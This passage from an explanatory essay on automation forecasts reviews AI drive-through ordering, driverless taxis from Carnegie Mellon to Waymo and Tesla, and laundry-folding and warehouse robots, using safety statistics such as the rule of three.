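McDonald's then worked with IBM and expanded the trial to more than 100 restaurants, but ended it in 2024. Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) attributes the decision to accuracy problems. Five years after Kempczinski's forecast, ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reported that the company was testing a new system, ArchIQ. McDonald's plans to start its American rollout in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window. This could catch a missing burger, but it may miss an error that began with a misheard order, because the bag can match the weight of the order as recorded.

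Other chains moved faster. Revell's *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026) reports that Taco Bell had voice ordering at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by July 2026. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month this way. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the number needing help from staff has halved since January, and that customers can switch between English and Spanish mid-order.

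These systems still depend heavily on staff. The same article cites a 2026 study by QSR Magazine, a restaurant trade publication, in which mystery shoppers visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The AI completed 40% of the orders they observed without an employee stepping in, twice the previous year's rate. Kempczinski's figures implied a rate of 80% for McDonald's in 2021, but McDonald's counted its own orders at ten restaurants, and the shoppers visited other chains.

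The doubling may reflect a modest improvement in each part of the conversation. If an order takes five exchanges and an employee may have to step in at any of them, a system that completes 20% of orders alone succeeds at about 72% of exchanges, and one that completes 40% succeeds at about 83%. To complete 95% of orders alone, it would need to succeed at about 99%.

A system that needs help this often can still spread to hundreds of restaurants because employees are already there to take over. Someone packing bags can listen on a headset and step in within seconds. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that workers at the automated restaurants no longer have to take every order and are quitting less. Restaurants can therefore benefit from the technology long before it works unattended, so the number of installations is a poor measure of autonomy. Chick-fil-A,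 however, is keeping people in charge of taking orders, according to Sataua's *Who’s taking your fast-food order?* (2026).

| Event | Date | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 1976 | Understood sentences that people read aloud from a fixed grammar |
| Supervised product | 1990 | Took dictation with a pause after each word, while the user watched for mistakes |
| Unattended service in a limited domain | By 1999 | Gave share prices over the telephone |
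| General replacement of people | Not by late 2026 | Completed 40% of observed drive-through orders alone at three chains |

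## Driverless cars since 1995

Unlike a drive-through restaurant, a taxi company saves little from automation if it still has to pay someone to sit at the wheel, ready to take over. The companies building driverless taxis therefore had to remove that person before they had much of a business, and most badly underestimated how long that would take.

### Demonstrations and dates of service

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer found the lane in a camera image and turned the wheel. The computer steered for about 98% of the 2,849 miles. The researchers steered the rest and worked the accelerator and brakes throughout. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), recalls hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce at a conference as early as 1987 that a vehicle had driven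 itself at 90 km/h on an autobahn near Munich.

In November 2007 DARPA, the agency behind the speech programme of 1971, held the Urban Challenge, a race for cars with nobody aboard. The cars had to cover about 60 miles on a closed military base within six hours, obeying traffic rules among other robots and dozens of cars driven by professionals. Six of the eleven finalists finished. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

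Google then hired several of the competitors, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the winning Carnegie Mellon team. Their goal was for a car to drive ten 100-mile routes on public roads in California without anyone touching the controls, and they met it by autumn 2010. They could retry a route after a failed run, so the ten successes did not show how often the car would complete a route.

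In 2010, nearly every component of driving was already working on public roads, including lane keeping, obstacle detection, merging and route planning. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in some suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, ten years later.

| Event | Date | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 2007 | Drove around a closed course with nobody aboard |
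| Supervised product | 2017 | Carried invited Phoenix residents, with a safety driver at the wheel |
| Unattended service in a limited domain | 2020 | Carried the public in Phoenix suburbs with nobody at the wheel |
| General replacement of people | Not by late 2026 | Carried passengers in parts of 15 American metropolitan areas |

Waymo has grown quickly since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the company's fleet at 4,488 cars, and Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, its total driverless mileage rose from about 220 million to about 270 million, an increase of nearly 4 million miles a week. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000.

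### Forecasts and outcomes

Several of the forecasts below come from Brooks's post, which quotes other people's predictions and adds some new ones.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo took invited riders in 2017 with a safety driver, and the public in 2020 without one | On time with a safety driver, three years late without |
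| Urmson, 2015: his 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence in about 2020 | The only public driverless service covered some Phoenix suburbs | Wrong |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Tesla began removing safety monitors from its taxis in January 2026 | At least eight years late |
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume driverless car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 | Wrong |
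| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 | Wrong |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding its taxis in 2024 | Wrong |
| Urmson, 2019: small-scale deployments within five years | Waymo's Phoenix service opened in 2020 | Right |
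| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of cars within five years | Waymo still had fewer than 5,000 in late 2026 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas in 2020 that need no attention from anyone | None | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with a free choice of stops in a major American city before 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 | Too pessimistic by about eight years |
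| Brooks, 2019: no Tesla taxis without safety drivers at the end of 2020 | None | Right |
| Brooks, 2019: driverless cars will probably need changes to roads and communication between vehicles | Waymo's cars use ordinary streets, though the company maps them first | Wrong so far |

Every forecast that driverless cars would be numerous by a given year failed. The most accurate optimistic forecasts, Brin's and Urmson's first one from 2019, said only that people would be able to ride in such cars somewhere. Few people, even among enthusiasts, believed Musk's forecast of a million driverless cars on the road in 2020, and Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in AI companies, offered to eat the cars if it came true. Ford, GM, Lyft and Tesla had investors to impress, so their public dates may not reflect what their engineers believed.

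Brooks's near-term forecasts were better than the companies', but his longer-term forecasts were worse. He was right that firms could not go from no driverless cars to tens of thousands in a year or two. But he expected companies to avoid the hard cases by modifying the roads, whereas Waymo avoided many of them by choosing where to drive. It is too early to judge Urmson's 2019 forecast that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to phase in fully, which Brooks thought optimistic for a car that can go anywhere.

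### Rare situations

One reader offered Brooks a ride in a Tesla at 75 mph to show how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that "average case performance does not include edge case performance" and that edge cases were delaying deployment.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. A car that drives 10,000 miles will meet about one of them. Engineers who test for a million miles will have seen only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, so most of the odd situations their customers meet will be new to the engineers. Bar-Hillel found the same long tail in translation, but unlike a difficult sentence, a difficult situation on the road can't be left for a person to deal with later. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, its fleet would meet each kind every two or three weeks.

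The recalls Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, contain several real examples. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision at a junction where a car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from it.

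In all three cases the car had detected the hazard or the signal and begun a sensible response, so it would have passed a test of detection alone. Fixing such a failure can also take more than one attempt. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, because most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had installed the update.

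### Predicting other people

A driver has to act on what other people are about to do. If a pedestrian steps towards the kerb, a driverless car must estimate whether she will stop there, and its own speed may affect her decision. Engineers can test predictions against recorded traffic, but the people in a recording don't react to the car under test, for example by braking to let it merge or speeding up to keep it out.

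A fatal crash in March 2018 shows that a driverless car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to predict her path. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it did not recognize that she was crossing in front of the car. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

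### Taking out the safety driver

Before that crash, Uber's cars were falling short of the company's target of no more than one safety-driver intervention every 13 miles. Most interventions would not have become crashes without the driver, so the intervention rate overstates how often the cars would have crashed on their own. But a company that removes the driver has to find out which interventions prevented crashes.

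A driverless car also needs something safe to do when it can't continue. On a slow city street it can usually stop, and Brooks expected the early services to rely on this. But even stopping requires judgement. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, which is normally right after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company never resumed the service.

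Steering along a highway was among the first parts of driving that computers learned, in the 1980s and 1990s. But a car that stops in its lane on a freeway creates a new danger, and Waymo began offering the public freeway rides without a human fallback only in November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix.

### How many miles would prove it

Suppose cars of some kind have fatal accidents at a rate of r per mile. The chance that they drive n miles without one is

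(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, you need enough miles that cars with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln 0.05 / r ≈ 3 / r

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, if an AI office agent pays 300 invoices without a mistake, a company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 invoices without a mistake, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many.

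In their 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years.

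That is also the most favourable case, with no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it rises to nearly 580 million. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. All these figures assume that the cars stay the same, but companies keep changing the software.

When Waymo opened its Phoenix service in October 2020, its cars there had driven about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel and roughly 6 million with a safety driver. By the rule of three, 65,000 miles were too few to show even that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo instead relied on simulation, test tracks and supervised driving, started in an easy area, and collected most of its statistical evidence from the service after it opened.

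### What 270 million miles establish

Waymo now has enough miles for a serious comparison with human drivers. The comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts only Waymo miles with no human driver. According to Waymo (2026), the human figures cover the same areas and period, and crashes count on both sides regardless of fault. The results through June 2026 are in Waymo's online safety data and its summary of them. The table gives the reported reductions, with approximate crash counts calculated from them.

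| Type of crash | Reported reduction | Expected from average drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | 58 | 3 |

An average driver covering these miles would therefore be in an injury crash about once every 264,000 miles, and a Waymo car about once every 1.5 million. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it also publishes files that link the crashes to the reports it must send to NHTSA (Waymo, 2025), so outsiders can check its count. Crashes involving human drivers are harder to count because people often don't report minor ones to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing.

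The figures compare Waymo's cars with an average driver, and some drivers are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be a tougher standard. One can also learn little from the figures about ten of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas, or about freeways, since most of the miles were driven before public freeway rides began. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab, quoted in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), adds that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of these miles.

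Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. That distance is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumed no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A count that ignores fault has to include that crash, although Waymo was plainly not to blame.

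### Remote help and mapped areas

A Waymo car with nobody in it can get help from people. If the software can't determine whether a row of cones closes the lane, it can send the question and the camera images to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path. The car does all the steering and braking itself. The SAE standard distinguishes this *remote assistance* from *remote driving*, in which someone steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*).

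Remote assistance is safer than remote driving if the connection drops. A car with a remote driver may crash, while a car waiting for advice stays where it is and its passenger arrives late. Remote assistance is also cheaper. If each car needed a minute of advice an hour, one worker could in principle serve 60 cars, but fewer in practice because requests would sometimes overlap.

Reimer objects that Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving" because so many people work behind the scenes. By the definition used here, the cars are unattended in the sense that nobody has to react in time to prevent a crash. But the service is not fully autonomous, because some trips would not finish without human help.

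Waymo also offers rides only in areas it has mapped in advance, recording details such as lanes, kerbs and signals. In California, the state must approve the area too. Until November 2025, Waymo's Northern California permits covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Sierra Daily News reports that rules California adopted in April 2026 also let local emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars.

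A company can shrink the operating domain as well as expand it. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix for flooded roads, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, according to NHTSA. Shrinking the domain is a fast and effective safety measure, but it makes the arrival of driverless cars hard to date, because a service can stop driving on a kind of road it had added the year before.

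### The freeway pause of 2026

In April 2026, five months after Waymo opened its freeway service, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo describes these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

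Waymo gave two possible causes for the May incidents. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Testing any single component would not reveal the second cause, because avoiding hazards is normally good behaviour. In these incidents, it may have sent the cars through the cones.

The seven cars all ran the same software, so if one made a mistake, the next was likely to make it too. Human drivers don't pose this risk in the same way. Shared errors also limit how well voting between copies of a language model works.

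Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 cars. Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that still entered one. According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of rides to late July.

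The fix did not prevent further incidents. Rivers reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two cases that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

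On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides outside California, although it kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall of all 4,488 cars over the closed lanes. It had no permanent remedy, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for doing so.

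Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. They therefore don't affect the 82% figure, and injuries would not have changed it much. At the pace they drove in spring, Waymo's cars would have covered about 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Over that distance, average drivers would have had about 83 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars about 15 at their usual rate. Even if all eleven incidents had injured someone, Waymo would have had 26, still 69% fewer than average drivers.

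How often a car enters a closure when it comes to one is the important rate for someone working behind the cones. Waymo's June recall report lists the entries but omits the number of closures its cars handled correctly. A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous around construction if construction is a small part of its driving, so Waymo's safety claim and the DMV's order can both be justified.

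### Tesla's unsupervised taxis

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees aboard as safety monitors, and began removing them on 22 January 2026. By July, driverless Model Y cars were also giving rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in September that Tesla had more than 200 taxis without safety drivers, compared with Waymo's 4,000. Tesla then launched the Cybercab, a purpose-built taxi. By October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated the company's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000.

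In July Tesla told investors that its unsupervised taxis had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead, a critic of the company, finds three driverless crashes a month from May to July in Tesla's reports to NHTSA, so the claim holds only if none of those crashes counts as notable. Even with no incidents, 380,000 miles would be too few to show that the cars match the average driver, who has one injury crash per 264,000 miles. By the rule of three, they would show with 95% confidence only that the cars have at most one incident per 127,000 miles.

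Motorhead counts 24 crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles through September, including nine in August. At least one sent someone to hospital. The total can't be compared with Waymo's injury figures, because companies must also report minor bumps. Over 2 million miles, you would expect average drivers in Waymo's cities to have seven or eight injury crashes and Waymo to have one or two. A complete count of Tesla's injury crashes could therefore begin to show whether its rate differs from an average driver's, but not whether it differs from Waymo's.

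Tesla's Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months in service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That count includes more than driverless trips. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the crashes happened on driverless taxi duty at no more than about 5 mph, and both crashes with injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver. NHTSA is also considering a petition, submitted with three videos, alleging that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

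For forecasters, the more important dispute is over who is driving. Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the taxi remotely, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the employee took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no case of a remote operator driving. The five crashes don't show how often Tesla uses remote drivers, but on those trips the company still relied on a human fallback, working remotely instead of in the car.

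## Robots that handle objects

Unlike a driverless car, which mostly avoids touching things, a robot that folds shirts or stocks shelves touches them constantly, and each touch can move something the next step depends on.

### Folding laundry since 2010

In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, got a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never seen. It picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, folded it and put it on a stack. It folded all 50 towels it was given one at a time, and also a pile of five, according to *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010). Each towel took about 25 minutes. The team's video ran at 50 times normal speed, as Torrone points out in *Towel folding robot*.

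Speed and variety were bigger obstacles for the towel-folding robot than its failure rate. Working around the clock, it would have folded about 58 towels a day, and its method of looking for the corners of a rectangle would be little help with a sweater. By the rule of three, its 50 successes without a failure also show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 6%. A forecaster who looked only at the success rate would have thought the problem nearly solved.

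Companies then tried to sell machines built only to fold clothes. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) reports that the firm behind Laundroid, a $16,000 Japanese machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared repeatedly at the CES trade show but never reached customers. The report attributes these failures to high costs and poor reliability.

Sixteen years after the Berkeley result, Popular Science published *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026). The word "finally" makes sense if it refers to folding towels in workplaces rather than laboratories. Nikitas (2026) writes in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* that the French company Gobano reports a 99.5% success rate in an industrial laundry, and that its robot has folded towels for 18 hours without human help.

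Mixed clothing in people's homes is much harder. In autumn 2026 the American company Sunday put its wheeled robot, Memo, in 20 homes it had never been in, with no extra training for each home. The households came from the waiting list for a trial. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo folded 1,860 items over 121 sessions without a hardware failure and needed no remote operator for 99.8% of its working time.

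That 99.8% is a share of time, so it doesn't measure how many items Memo folded well or how many sessions it finished alone. If each item took two minutes, the work took 62 hours, and people controlled the robot for about seven and a half minutes of it. Each takeover lasted less than three minutes on average, so there must have been at least three, or about one every 40 sessions. This is impressive for unfamiliar homes, but Sunday still had people ready to take over.

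| System | Items | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley, 2010 | Towels in a laboratory | 50 of 50 folded, at about 25 minutes each |
| Gobano, 2026 | Towels in an industrial laundry | 99.5% success; 18 hours without help |
| Memo, 2026 | Mixed laundry in 20 homes | No remote operator for 99.8% of working time |

Some home robots still take several minutes per garment and may fail on an unfamiliar type, according to 凤凰网科技. On the four events used to date the other cases, laundry folding looks like this:

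| Event | Date | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 2010 | Folded towels in a laboratory |
| Supervised product | 2026, as a trial | Folded mixed laundry in homes, with remote operators available |
| Unattended service in a limited domain | 2026, on Gobano's account | Folded towels in an industrial laundry |
| General replacement of people | Not by late 2026 | People still fold nearly all household laundry |

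### Two competitions in 2015

In May 2015, 26 teams brought robots to Seattle for the first Amazon Picking Challenge. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 products from a shelf and put them in a tub, with no human control. The teams knew the 25 possible products in advance, and the shelves were much emptier than those in a real warehouse.

At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, the winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. Together, the teams picked 36 correct items, about one in nine of those they could have picked, and about half the teams scored nothing. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person does a harder version of the job at about 400 items an hour with very few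 errors.

Three years earlier, the roboticist Gill Pratt had said in a keynote that grasping was a solved problem. Correll and colleagues think this view came partly from research on isolated objects on tables. On a shelf, the hard part is often reaching the object and getting it out.

Some of the failures came from weak components. Most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh, and the robots retrieved a small boxed spark plug only once, although it was on every robot's list. Teams rated perception and grasping as the hardest parts of the challenge.

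Other robots had parts that worked individually but failed when combined. Team A.R.'s robot looked very promising in warm-ups. In its trial, the arm's planned path to a glue bottle wound the gripper's vacuum hose around the arm, because the team had not properly accounted for the hose in the planner. Some other teams had not modelled the lip of the shelf, and some broke their systems with last-minute software changes. The hall's lighting also caused trouble, so Duke's team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the light. Half the teams scored nothing "despite having developed impressive sub-systems", which Correll and colleagues blame on system integration.

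The winner did without at least two components that experts considered necessary. It used suction, which needs only one point of contact, so it didn't have to plan where to put fingers. It also adjusted its movements using cameras, pressure sensors and force sensors instead of planning collision-free paths in advance.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals took place in California in early June 2015. Pratt ran the programme, which was inspired by the Fukushima nuclear accident. The 23 robots had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble and climb stairs. Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winning robot, from South Korea's KAIST, took just under 45 minutes. It could kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking.

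Operators directed these robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately interrupted, so the robots had to do some things alone. Many fell over, and only one, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got up by itself. The ability to recover from a fall was a component that the others lacked.

MIT's robot, by contrast, fell out of its car on the first day because its operators had left the driving controller running. The controller worked correctly but should have been off by then. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, whose robot attempted every task without falling, later compared the teams' accounts. They concluded that better interaction between operators and robots would have been the cheapest way to improve performance.

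### Why physical mistakes are hard to repair

A system can complete a long chain of steps despite making errors, as the repair arithmetic showed, but only if it can notice and undo them. A coding agent that damages a file can restore the previous version. But if a robot drops a jar while putting away groceries, the jar may roll under a table or break, and the robot then has a different task from the one it planned.

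Mistakes with laundry are unusually easy to recover from. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, quoted by 凤凰网科技, points out that dropping a garment rarely damages it. *FoldNet++* (2026), which describes a system for folding T-shirts, found that most failures were temporary and that the robot could usually recover with enough time. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by having a robot check whether it has grasped the cloth. If it hasn't, it returns to its position before the grasp and tries a different spot. It folded successfully 75.2% of the time on 33 real garments, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. Success at folding is therefore weak evidence about washing dishes, where a failed attempt may break a plate.

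Robots also have little sense of touch. Only five of the 25 teams surveyed after the Amazon challenge used force control, and only three of the robots described had any feedback in the gripper. People rely heavily on touch. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a volunteer with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match.

Practice on real robots is also slow. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, ran about 9,000 test episodes of household chores in a simulator, covering nearly 1,000 simulated hours. One real robot working eight hours a day would need about 125 days for this, plus the time someone spends resetting the kitchen after each attempt. Larchenko's team could also save the simulated scene just before a difficult grasp and return to it, which a real robot can't do.

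The researchers found that many episodes ended because of a single failed grasp. Their robot had learned from human demonstrations, which contained almost no recoveries from mistakes. When they gave the language model GPT-6 Astra short recovery problems taken from these failures, it solved every one they tried, so recovery may be achievable. But when they let Astra step in during full tasks, they found no improvement they could attribute to it.

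### What general robot models changed

The Berkeley robot had a hand-built method for finding corners and a fixed sequence of folds. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead trained *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These models are end-to-end systems, so the same network can learn to fold a shirt and to clear a table.

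Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trained its first such model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data and showed it folding laundry in 2024. In 2025 its successor, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The next version learned from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. People corrected the robot when it went wrong, and a second network learned to predict how close each situation was to success. The robot model learned to favour actions that improved this prediction.

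On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. *π*0.6* (2025) tested laundry folding on 11 types of item, from towels to button-up shirts, and box assembly in a real factory. A strict test gave the robot 200 seconds to fold one orange T-shirt, which started flat and had to end with its collar facing up. That is far less than 25 minutes a towel, though the shirt started in an easier position.

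The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition run in simulation, measures progress on whole chores such as cooking hot dogs or putting shoes on a rack. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of every task. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, who came second in 2026, give the official results for both years:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, compared with a human operating the robot | 2 times | 1.5 times |
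| Winner's partial-credit score (out of 1) | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Winner's rate of finishing the whole task | 12.4% | 48.2% |

The 2026 winner, a team called The North Star, finished nearly four times as large a share of tasks as the 2025 winner, with less time for each. The North Star had finished only 7.6% a year earlier, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. He and colleagues' system finished about 38% of the 50 original tasks, so the improvement is not due to the new tasks being easier. A forecaster who concluded from the 2025 scores that household robots were decades away would have to reconsider.

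The human demonstrations lasted about six minutes on average, so the best robot has roughly even odds of completing a six-minute chore. Those odds apply only in simulation, to chores it has trained for.

Much of the improvement came from putting components back around the general model. The basic model built by He and colleagues finished 21.3% of tasks. The complete system, which added specialist versions for groups of similar tasks and for picking, placing, opening and closing, and a separate network that estimates progress on the task, finished 40.9%. Another entry, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), finished 27.2% with one model and 45.4% with its complete system on the public test. An entry using the same method finished only 32.0% on the organisers' private test, so public scores may overstate how well these systems work.

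A language model can also control the robot directly. Larchenko and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 14 tasks on which their trained model did badly. Astra's average partial-credit score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the trained model. But Astra took about 17 times longer than real time, and the simulator paused while it computed, whereas a real scene would have kept changing.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what goes wrong between the parts. The researchers trained separate skills and tested each from a clean starting position taken from a human demonstration. Picking up objects worked in 28 of 29 attempts, opening doors in 7 of 7 and moving to a target in 27 of 35. Across all the skills tested this way, 87% of attempts succeeded. When the researchers chained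 the same skills together on ten chores, the robot completed on average only 19.5% of the steps in the plan and almost never finished a chore.

Failures compounding across steps explain only part of this. If a robot had an independent 87% chance of succeeding at each of 12 steps and stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 44% of the plan on average. Rui's robot averaged 22%, 8% and 0% on the three chores with 12-step plans, even though it could retry. The robot attempted each chore only three times, but the gap is large.

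Rui and colleagues explain that a skill can succeed and still leave the robot in a bad position for the next one. The robot may move to where it can see a can but not reach it, or open a door that then hides the object it needs. Each skill had learned from tidy starting positions and rarely from the positions other skills leave the robot in. The investment agent that lost its client's limits at a handoff had a similar problem. The robot's next skill can't receive its input in a different format, though, because the input is the position of the robot and everything around it.

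### Warehouses and homes

Correll and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing or near-future technology could plausibly automate the kind of warehouse work tested in the Amazon challenge, but that industrial use would probably require substantial scientific progress. That year's winning robot picked 9 of 12 items from more crowded shelves, and the top ten teams' average picking score rose by 38%, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016).

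Amazon had already found a way to automate much of the work without needing robots to grasp items. Its wheeled robots carry whole shelves to people, who pick out the items. In 2025, ten years after the first challenge, the company introduced Vulcan, an arm with force sensors that stows and picks items from crowded fabric compartments. Amazon said that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses at speeds similar to its workers'. When Vulcan can't move an item, it signals for a person to help.

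A robot that handles three-quarters of the stock is valuable in a warehouse because software can send the rest to people who already work there. The company also chooses the shelves, lighting and containers, and a failed pick usually delays work by a few seconds. A household has no staff to handle what the robot can't, so the owner would have to take over. Matei Ciocarlie, a roboticist at Columbia University quoted by 凤凰网科技, calls the home the ultimate unstructured environment, with furniture, pets and children in the way.

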